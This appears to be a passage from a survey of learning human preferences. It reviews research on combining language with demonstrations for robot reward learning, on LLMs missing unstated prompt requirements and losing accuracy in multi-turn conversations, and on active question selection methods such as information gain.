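Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 and collected data from pairs of people who played a booking game. One player received made-up preferences over eight flight features and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other had to choose flights for them in later rounds. The players produced 2,568 messages over 813 games, and the researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing.

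The learner then had to pick the best flight from new sets of three, without further messages. It was right 59.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A version that used only the flights people asked for scored 52.8%, and one that used only their descriptions of preferences scored 57.8%. A learner given three of the eight preferences exactly and no information about the rest would score 60.2%.

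The words clearly helped, but adding the choices improved on the words alone by only 1.3 points. Words were most useful early in a game, because people mentioned their strongest preferences first. Later, people tended to repeat those preferences, while each new choice of flight revealed something about all eight features. The test games were the ones in which people had communicated best, so ordinary users would probably be harder to understand.

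Sumers and colleagues separate two kinds of sentence that Lin and colleagues' speakers mixed. An instruction names an action, such as picking the spotted red mushroom. A description gives information about the reward, such as that spotted mushrooms are tasty. Which is more useful depends on how many choices the listener will make before the speaker can help again. If that number is H, a helpful speaker should value a sentence at

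(1/H) × its value for the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × its average value for future choices

With H = 1, only the present choice counts, and an instruction is best. With H = 4, future choices have three quarters of the weight, and a description usually does better because it still applies when there are no spotted red mushrooms.

In an experiment, 99 people advised imaginary tourists who were each visiting one mushroom patch that the adviser could see and up to three that the adviser couldn't. The advisers picked 2,772 sentences from menus. They preferred instructions when the tourist was visiting only the visible patch and descriptions otherwise, as the model predicts.

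Sumers and colleagues compared listeners by the average reward they would earn in future patches. A literal listener earned 0.79. Pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed H earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that knew the true H earned 0.93. Another listener inferred H from the sentence, since an instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking only of the present choice, and earned 0.94. Its advantage over the listener that knew the true H is tiny, but it shows that people didn't follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters controlled H. Under the theory, speakers should also exaggerate when this would improve the tourist's choices, but participants regularly preferred a true statement that would earn the tourist less.

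The distinction matters more as assistants work for longer without supervision. If a user says "book the hotel by the station" and that hotel is full, the assistant has little information for choosing another. If the user has also said that their mother can't manage stairs, the assistant can choose sensibly.

### Combining words with demonstrations

Demonstrations and instructions can each be ambiguous in ways that the other resolves. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a robot arm delivers a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A path that curves away from the laptop may also bring the mug closer to the person, so the demonstration alone doesn't show whether the user cares about the laptop or the person. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't name an object, but combined with the curved path, it points to the laptop.

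The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, covering the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the laptop, the table and the person. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). This list of marks is the mask. Hwang and colleagues then train a neural reward model, which takes both the state and the instruction as input, to minimise

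L = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_IRL is the usual loss from maximum entropy IRL, which is low when the demonstrations score well compared with other paths. λ here sets the weight of the second part, which for each state s is

L_mask = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to the jth number. If that number is relevant, its term is zero. If it is irrelevant, the model pays a penalty whenever the noise changes the reward, so it learns to ignore that number. Simply deleting the irrelevant numbers would have the same aim, but any mistake by GPT-4o would then remove useful information for good.

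When an instruction is vague, another language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the user says "stay away" and the demonstration bends away from the table, the model rewrites the instruction as "stay away from the table". If several objects fit, it returns several versions.

The simulation included 242 possible preferences, each specifying whether a person wanted the mug near each of several things, far from it, or didn't care. A version without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Deleting the numbers that the masks marked as irrelevant worked well when the masks were perfect but poorly with GPT-4o's masks.

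Hwang and colleagues tested vague instructions on six simple preferences, each about one object, by leaving out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). GPT-5 included the correct full instruction among its answers 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how well GPT-4o's masks then matched the true ones.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
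|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Rewriting removed many false alarms, but slightly more of what mattered was missed, presumably because GPT-5 sometimes chose the wrong object. On preferences not used in training, the full method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often on average than the version with neither masks nor rewriting. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of GPT-5's five rounds of answers.

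They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm from two experts. When the robot used the learned reward to choose among recorded paths, masking reduced how far its choices fell short of the best path by 44.8% compared with the unmasked version. Perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%. Choosing among recorded paths is an easier test than having the robot search for its own, as Tien and colleagues' spinning arm showed. Masks would help with the spinning arm, because joint speed was irrelevant there, but not with the spoon behind the person's head, because the spoon's position mattered.

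A more serious problem is that the masks treat anything the instruction doesn't mention as irrelevant. For "stay away from the laptop", Hwang and colleagues count a mask as accurate if it keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop. Such a mask leaves out the hand's rotation, so training teaches the reward model to give the same reward whether or not the mug tips over. This works in their simulation because the instructions came from the full list of what the simulated person wanted. A real user who asks the arm to avoid the laptop almost certainly also wants the coffee to stay in the mug, and didn't think it needed saying.

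*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) better handles features the user doesn't mention. The robot already has an estimate of the user's preferences, and the user corrects the robot by pushing it and speaking at the same time. A language model picks out the features the user is talking about, suggests how much each weight should change, and gives its confidence. The robot keeps its current estimate for unmentioned features almost unchanged, so an existing preference for upright mugs would survive an instruction about the laptop.

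For each feature, combining the push, the words and the current estimate gives

change in weight = (push + μ/v) / (1/p + 1/v)

Here, μ is the change the language model suggests, v is its variance (low when the model is confident), and p sets how freely the weight may move. Suppose the push alone would change the laptop's weight by 0.5, p is 1 and the language model suggests a change of 2. If the user said "stay away from the laptop", v might be 0.25, and the weight changes by 1.7. If they said only "stay away!", v might be 4, and the weight changes by 0.8. For a feature they didn't mention, p might be 0.01, and the same push changes its weight by only 0.005. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using pushes alone or combining pushes and language by simpler rules.

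### Inferring a goal from words and actions

Sometimes the user is working on a task and asks for help, rather than demonstrating how to do it. In an example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" They don't give a number, but the plates show that they need three of each.

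Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system, CLIPS, lists every goal the person might have and works out a joint plan for reaching each one. It calculates how likely the person's actions are under each plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely their words are. Multiplying these probabilities gives a distribution over goals, and the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If a request to unlock a red door could refer to either of two doors, CLIPS picks the one that leads to more of the gems the person may want.

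In puzzles with four possible goals, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 74% when it used both words and actions, 55% with words alone, and 31% with actions alone. Human participants averaged 67%, and GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, averaged 29%. The puzzles were small enough for CLIPS to consider every possible goal, which it couldn't do for a request like planning a weekend in Lisbon.

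General-purpose models don't need a list of goals, but they have done poorly at this kind of inference. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 400 text-based household scenes in which a person takes several actions and then asks a robot for something. When the request was literal, GPT-5 fetched the right object 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the prompt. When it had to infer the person's goal from their earlier actions, it succeeded about 18% of the time. When the request also depended on how people use language or on their likely preferences, its success rate fell to 7% or 8%.

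One of the two prompting methods told the model to work out the person's goal before planning its own actions. The other added a generated description and picture of each step. The results did not differ significantly. GPT-5 had one attempt per scene and couldn't ask questions, and the text doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity in some of the hardest requests, so low scores on those are partly due to the requests themselves. The 18% is harder to excuse because the text included the person's earlier actions. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do considerably better.

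## What prompts leave out and how models fill it in

A clearly worded request can still omit something important. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their main example is a travel assistant. The developer's instructions cover the task and tone, rule out bookings, and ask the model to clarify ambiguous preferences. A user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The instructions don't specify whether the model should mention visas or warn about the weather. An itinerary without a visa reminder fully complies with the prompt, but border officials may turn away a traveller who relies on it.

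An omission differs from ambiguous wording and from conflicting instructions. If the user planning a weekend in Lisbon asks for a hotel "near the station", the phrase is ambiguous because Lisbon has several stations. If they ask for a plan that fits on one screen and lists every bus, tram and train connection, their instructions conflict. A careful reader can find both problems in the text, but an omission is harder to spot because no word in the prompt points to it.

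Omissions also cause more trouble for developers than for individual users. A user who gets an itinerary without visa information can ask for it, but a developer's prompt has to work for thousands of people whose conversations the developer will never read.

### How often models meet unstated requirements

Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. About a third came from prompts developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the rest, either by imagining possible failures or by examining the output of smaller models. Three people per task marked the requirements they thought important, and one vote was enough to keep a requirement on the list.

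Each test prompt included ten of a task's 20 requirements, and each requirement appeared in half the prompts, so the researchers could compare how a model behaved when a requirement was stated and when it was omitted. A validator, either a short program or a language model following a checklist, judged whether each answer met each requirement. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these judgments agreed with 95.6% of them.

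The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. When a prompt left out a requirement, the models met it 22.6% less often on average, and as much as 93.1% less often. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models met it at least 98% of the time when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
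| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |

The format figure probably reflects habit more than insight. A model that opens every answer with a summary will satisfy a developer who wants summaries, even if it has worked out nothing about that developer. A conditional requirement, such as warning about weather that could disrupt an activity, is harder to meet because the model has to notice that the condition applies. The 22.9% is also inflated, because the language-model validators counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply.

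Developers seem to write many requirements that models don't need and too few conditional ones. The models already did much of what the published prompts asked for, and only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional.

Some of the shortfall may come from requirements that few users would want. One requirement, for example, is that travel advice include a section on safety for people travelling alone, but a model that leaves this out of a family's itinerary hasn't made a mistake. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the differences between kinds of requirement.

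Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements a prompt contained, the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When they excluded requirements that conflicted with others, the standard deviation fell to 0.8% for stated requirements but stayed above 7% for unstated ones.

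Model updates had a similar effect. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama, compliance fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. An online shop that relied on either behavior would have seen it less often, even with the same prompt.

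These models are old, and their successors probably fill more gaps. Of the three, o3-mini did best, meeting 44.7% of unstated requirements at the 98% level. But an update that raises the average can still change which gaps a model fills, and developers who haven't written down their requirements can't test the new version against them.

### Why saying more is not enough

Stating every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models meet requirements less reliably when there are many of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

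Conflicts between requirements explain some of this. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement made the model more than 5% worse at meeting the other. For example, asking for a description of error handling makes it harder to keep an explanation of code accessible to beginners. But accuracy also fell without an apparent conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples, and Llama became 63.9% less likely to mention whether transport was available. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

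They then had an algorithm search for the best subset of requirements to state. It dropped about half of them, and Llama's average accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. For travel advice, accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%, but the shorter prompt was much cheaper to run.

A developer with a perfectly obedient model would still have to know what to write. Developers usually find missing requirements by reading sample answers until something looks wrong. Let p be the chance that a given sample reveals the omission. It is the product of three chances: that the requirement applies to the sample, that the model violates it, and that the developer notices. To have a 95% chance of finding the omission, the developer must read

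N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

samples. If visas matter for one trip in five, the model forgets them half the time and the developer never overlooks the omission, then p is 0.1 and N is 29. If the developer notices only half the omissions, N is 59. All this reading is for one requirement, and the developer would need to repeat it after each change to the prompt or the model.

### When the details arrive later

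In conversation, people often add missing details once they see what the assistant has assumed. This helps only if the assistant can revise its answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do so.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he's ready. Later messages give his speed and his target, and the last gives the melting rate. A model that answers before the melting rate is given will arrive at three hours instead of the correct five.

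Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

When the models received all the pieces of the instruction as a list in a single message, they did 95.1% as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording had little effect on performance. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces arrived over several messages, although the models had the same information by the end.

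Laban and colleagues measured loss of ability separately from loss of reliability by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score, which shows what a model can do when a run goes well, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading an instruction over several messages reduced aptitude by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%. For GPT-4.1, the 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, while the 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24. The model could still do most of the tasks, but users could no longer rely on it to do them.

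Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't fix this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's good and bad runs differed by about 3 points with a complete instruction and still by around 30 with a divided one. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The main cause seems to be that models answer too soon. They fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a full solution, and keep it even when later messages contradict it. Long replies make this worse because they contain more assumptions that the model can later mistake for the user's requirements. The two reasoning models in the study wrote replies 33% longer than the others and did no better. Models showed no such decline on a translation task, where each message added sentences to translate and didn't require them to change what they had already written.

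Repeating all the earlier details in every message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in one message.

The researchers believe that real conversations go even worse than their simulations, because real users may change their minds or never supply every detail. That is plausible, but real users can also correct the model's mistakes. Someone who sees "three hours" can object that the model forgot about the melting, whereas the simulated user just moved on to the next detail.

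### Whether newer models do better

Newer models still lose accuracy, but less than earlier ones did. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the decline shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on both older and newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, dividing the instruction lowered the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 0.193, Grok 4.5's by 0.164 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.137. Luna's loss was about 29% smaller than GPT-4o's. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from ability and how much from reliability.

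The same study also tested whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. The researchers replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. In tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when models had to issue commands to other software and usually hurt when they were writing code, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. A few of the failures might have become successes on any second attempt. Li and colleagues checked this for one model, Qwen3-14B, on a sample of conversations and found that removing the replies helped considerably more than trying again with them in place.

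Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, extended the test to assistants that look up documents before answering, which is closer to what a travel assistant does. When users revealed their question gradually, answer quality across ten models fell by an average of 11.7% if the search used all their messages so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest one. In the first case, unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points on a 100-point scale.

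Only part of that loss came from the conversation. When the models answered from memory, they lost 4 points in total, but they lost 2.5 even when they received the reworded pieces in a single message. Losses also varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although its unreliability nearly doubled. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both formats but lost 5.4 points.

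This makes it doubtful that general ability alone will remove the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) goes further and argues that larger models cannot solve it, because it comes from the gap between what users express and what models understand. It proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the assistant reads them. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, instead trained models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. This substantially reduced performance losses that had reached 65%, and the benefit carried over to harder mathematics and to questions about long documents. Training on instructions split across messages therefore seems promising, but developers have little reason to try it because most benchmarks provide complete instructions.

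### Where the defaults come from

When a prompt leaves something open, the model falls back on defaults. It learns many of them in post-training, when developers use human comparisons and other methods to turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. Yang and colleagues think this is why models are so good at meeting unstated format requirements, which are much the same for most users. Some of these defaults will be accidental, such as the bias toward longer responses that reward models can pick up from their training data.

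Developers also publish rules for how their models should read a request. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to respect "the letter and spirit of instructions" and to consider what their author would most plausibly want. In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic wants them to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards.

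Such rules can exclude extreme responses to the Lisbon request. An assistant would be reading the budget too literally if it spent 899 of the 900 euros on flights and a hotel, leaving one euro for food, and reading the request too liberally if it switched the trip to Porto because hotels there are cheaper. But many itineraries fall between these extremes, some with a note about stairs and some without, and the rules don't determine which one the assistant should give. The rules are underspecified too, so the model's training has to supply the rest. Still, anyone can read the rules and object to them, which isn't possible with a habit encoded in a network's weights.

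A reward learner with limited data fills gaps much as a prompted model does, and in both cases nobody deliberately chooses how. When every demonstration had the laptop on the left of the table, whether the learner avoided the laptop or the left side depended on its inductive bias. Similarly, a travel prompt that omits the weather permits itineraries with or without a weather warning, and which one the user gets depends on the model's defaults.

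The result is then hard to see in familiar cases. The robot behaves well until someone moves the laptop, and the travel assistant seems fine until a user plans a hike in the rainy season. A change that looks irrelevant can also alter the outcome, as a different pretraining seed did for Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models and a version update did for GPT-4o. For robots and assistants alike, the remedy is to test situations in which the possible behaviours differ, which developers can't do until they have thought of the requirement.

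The two kinds of default come from different sources. The robot's network had no information about coffee or laptops beyond its demonstrations, so it had no basis for favouring the laptop over the left side of the table. A language model has been trained on an enormous number of travel guides, complaints and questions from worried tourists, and then on people's judgments of its answers, so its defaults contain information about what people want. Users can therefore sensibly leave a good deal unsaid, as they would with a human travel agent, especially where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as a hotel in the same city as the rest of the trip.

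Defaults are also limited by this origin, because they describe people in general. The low figure for conditional requirements suggests that models are least dependable when a need arises only in particular circumstances, even if the prompt reveals them. In the Lisbon example, the user is travelling with a parent who cannot manage stairs but hasn't said so. Unless the assistant asks, a default that suits most visitors could easily put that parent on the third floor of a building with no lift.

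## Choosing which question to ask: methods from robotics

Every question takes the user's time, and some questions reveal much more than others. When a robot arm asks someone to choose between two paths, the answer carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this an important limitation of comparisons, since a demonstration shows what a person does at every step. Roboticists have therefore put a lot of work into choosing which paths to show.

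### Updating on each answer

Most of their methods repeat the same steps. The robot keeps a probability distribution b(w) over the reward weights and chooses a question Q, usually a pair of trajectories. The person gives an answer q, and the robot updates the distribution:

new b(w) ∝ P(q | Q, w) · b(w)

Here P(q | Q, w) is the assumed model of how people answer, usually Boltzmann rationality. In the mug example, suppose w, the penalty for each second above the laptop, could be 0.1, 1 or 10, and the robot considers these equally likely. It offers the direct path and the 1.4-metre detour, and the user picks the detour. With β = 1, the robot updates its probabilities for w as follows.

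| Penalty w | Probability before | Chance that this user picks the detour | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 45% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 83% | 36% |
| 10 | 33% | almost 100% | 44% |

The answer changes the distribution only a little, because even a user who hardly minds the laptop would pick the detour almost half the time. A 3-metre detour would have been a better test, since the three kinds of user would pick it 14%, 50% and almost 100% of the time.

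Planning the best sequence of questions in advance is impractical for all but tiny problems, so robots usually choose only the best next question. To do this, they must score each candidate question, and one obvious way of scoring has a serious flaw.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most "volume" from the distribution. When an answer arrives, the robot multiplies the probability of each w by P(q | Q, w). Before it rescales the results to add up to 1, they add up to p(q), the overall chance of that answer. The missing 1 − p(q) is the volume removed. Its average over the possible answers is

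expected volume removed = 1 − Σ p(q)²

With two options, the value reaches its maximum of one half whenever the robot assigns both answers equal probability. This seems sensible, because there is little point in asking a question whose answer is predictable.

But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the person two identical paths also removes the maximum volume. The person can only pick at random, so the probability of every w falls by half. Rescaling then restores the distribution the robot started with, so the robot learns nothing even though the question removed half the volume.

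Volume removal still works fairly well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to an imperfect search for the best question. The search tends to find a pair of paths that scores higher than similar pairs but isn't the overall maximum. Such a pair is often more informative than two identical paths, so a better search algorithm could make the robot's questions worse.

Even when the paths differ, the person may not be able to tell them apart. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move when it picks up plates, and it starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal has the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because either answer halves the range.

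### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about w. They write it as

information gain = H(q | Q) − average over w of H(q | Q, w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(q | Q) measures how unsure the robot is about the person's answer. The subtracted term measures how unsure the robot would still be if it knew the person's weights, because the person might waver.

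Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and the robot asks which of two paths they prefer. It can show two identical paths, or a pair where people with one goal would choose the first path 90% of the time and people with the other goal would choose it 10% of the time.

| Paths shown | Answers under one goal | Answers under the other | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
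| Identical | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| Different | 90 to 10 | 10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits |

Volume removal considers only how unsure the robot is of the answer, which is the same in both cases. All of that uncertainty comes from the person choosing at random when the paths are identical, but about half of it comes from the robot not knowing the goal when they differ. With different paths, one answer raises the robot's probability for the right goal from 50% to 90% nine times in ten.

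This is also why information gain favours easy questions without an extra rule. If a person finds two options hard to tell apart, their answer is mostly noise. In the plate example, suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the person's preferred speed, and β = 1. Asking about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second yields about 0.007 bits, because people choose the option they prefer at most 55% of the time. Asking about 2 and 8 yields about 0.76 bits.

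"Easy" here means only that the person clearly prefers one option. Comparing two long videos of a seven-jointed arm can still be tiring. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, account for this by subtracting a penalty for effort from each question's information gain. The robot stops asking when even the best question's penalty exceeds its information gain.

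Suppose every available question is like the 90-to-10 pair, and the robot asks one only if it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits, since answering takes the user's time. The first question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If the second answer is equally reliable, the expected gain is 0.21 bits. If the two answers agree, a third question would add only 0.03, so the robot stops. Someone still has to decide how many bits justify a minute of the user's time, because the theory doesn't determine that.

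The 2019 paper also claimed that always asking the question with the highest information gain next is provably close to the best possible plan. The 2020 paper says there is no such guarantee. The guarantee would require questions to become less valuable as answers come in, but a surprising answer can make a later question more valuable.

### Tests with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users for each. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. Adding an "about equal" option helped both methods, and it helped volume removal a great deal because identical paths no longer had the highest score.

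In a study with real people, each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Fifteen people took part for simulated driving and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and twelve for a real robot arm. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

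These results show that information gain beats volume removal, but they don't show how many questions it saves compared with random choice. Sadigh and colleagues had found that learning was faster with volume removal than with unselected questions, so the same is probably true of information gain, at least in small tasks like these. The flaw in volume removal doesn't explain why active selection sometimes did worse than random choice for Christiano and colleagues, because their three networks' predictions would never differ for two identical clips.

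### Demonstrations first

Questions work better when the robot already has a rough idea of the goal. Palan and colleagues had combined demonstrations with comparisons, and the 2020 paper measures how many fewer questions the robot needs when it starts with a demonstration. Simulated users gave one demonstration or none, then answered questions chosen by volume removal.

| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions needed to do as well without one |
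|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Poor demonstrations can make the robot confident in the wrong weights, and it then needs extra questions to recover.

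Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. They trained it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration and 15 questions. They significantly preferred the robot trained with questions. The robot trained only with demonstrations had often learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it didn't try to reach the target when the obstacle was closer than in training. But participants didn't find the method with questions significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question.

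Bıyık and colleagues also prove that asking for demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative at any point, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. This argument strictly holds only for a single question, because picking the best next question each time may not produce the best series. In simulations with 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

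The proof also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration either way. Merker and colleagues found that people demonstrated differently after a robot named the feature it was unsure about. A few questions might therefore improve a later demonstration by making the person think about the laptop.

### Getting more from each question

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally important. If the only way round the laptop is the 1.4-metre detour, the arm should take it whether w is 1 or 10, so finding out which is a waste. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for these methods, includes an alternative by Wilde and colleagues that looks for pairs of plausible weights where acting on the wrong one would lose the most reward. The robot then shows the best path for each. This method needs fewer questions to produce good behaviour on a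 known task, but the robot may learn less that it could use on a different table.

A robot can also ask why someone preferred a path. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two ways of driving a car and then name the feature most responsible for their choice, such as speed or distance to other cars. The researchers assume that people usually name the feature with the largest difference between the paths, after each difference is multiplied by that feature's weight. If someone chooses a path that is both slower and further from other cars, the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered, but the feature they name helps to identify it.

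Ten participants answered 20 questions of each kind. When they later compared the driving learned from each set, they chose the version trained with feature questions 74% of the time. In a small pilot study, people's comparisons also became more reliable when the robot asked for a reason. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, so for a reward gap of 0.5, people would pick the better path 94% of the time instead of 69%. Giving a reason may have made people more careful, but the method also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to compare.

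*Active Inverse Reward Design* simplifies its questions in a similar way. When the system has already learned that Alice dislikes layovers, it gives them no weight in either of the reward functions it offers her. The two functions differ only in how they weight price and red-eye flights, so her choice is easy to interpret.

Letting people skip the feature question is useful but hard to plan for. For one simulated driver, allowing skips raised the probability the robot assigned to the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When Basu and colleagues also had the robot predict skips and choose its questions accordingly, that probability fell to 0.003. They suspect that volume removal, their method for selecting questions, worked badly with the more detailed model of the person.

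A more practical way to reduce the time people spend waiting between questions is to generate several questions at a time, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) do in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Taking the highest-scoring questions would produce a batch of near-copies, so their methods shortlist informative questions and pick a varied set from the shortlist. One method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one. With batches, the robot usually needs more questions in total, because it can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question.

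### Teaching people how to answer

All these methods take the way people answer as given. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer to fit the model the learner assumes. They used the delivery game with the van and sheep from Knox and colleagues' earlier study. Participants learned how the game was scored and then compared short clips of the van's route.

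The researchers tried to steer people towards judging clips either by summed reward or by regret, meaning how far the van's decisions fell short of the best ones. In one experiment, they showed the relevant number beside each clip. In another, they taught people to calculate it and had them practise with feedback. They also tried changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

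The table shows how often people gave the answer that someone following the model without mistakes would give. The first figure in each cell is for people the researchers didn't try to influence.

| Change | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
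| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the number had a large effect, but a developer can do this only if they already know the reward. Teaching also worked well in the original game, but in a new game it worked only for summed reward, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate and people were tired. Rewording the question had a smaller effect on summed reward and no significant effect on regret.

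Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people after the researchers excluded participants who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. They removed 19 of 49 participants from the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment. The figures therefore describe people who understood the task well, and ordinary raters may be harder to teach.

Answers that fit the model better didn't always lead to a better reward function. Data from people taught to judge by regret led to near-optimal driving more often. Data from people taught to judge by summed reward often led to poor driving, even though their answers fit that model much better than before. Too few of the clips ended early, so the learning algorithm couldn't detect a constant added to every step's reward. Teaching people how to answer couldn't make up for the missing comparisons, but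 adding 50 artificial ones with such clips improved the results.

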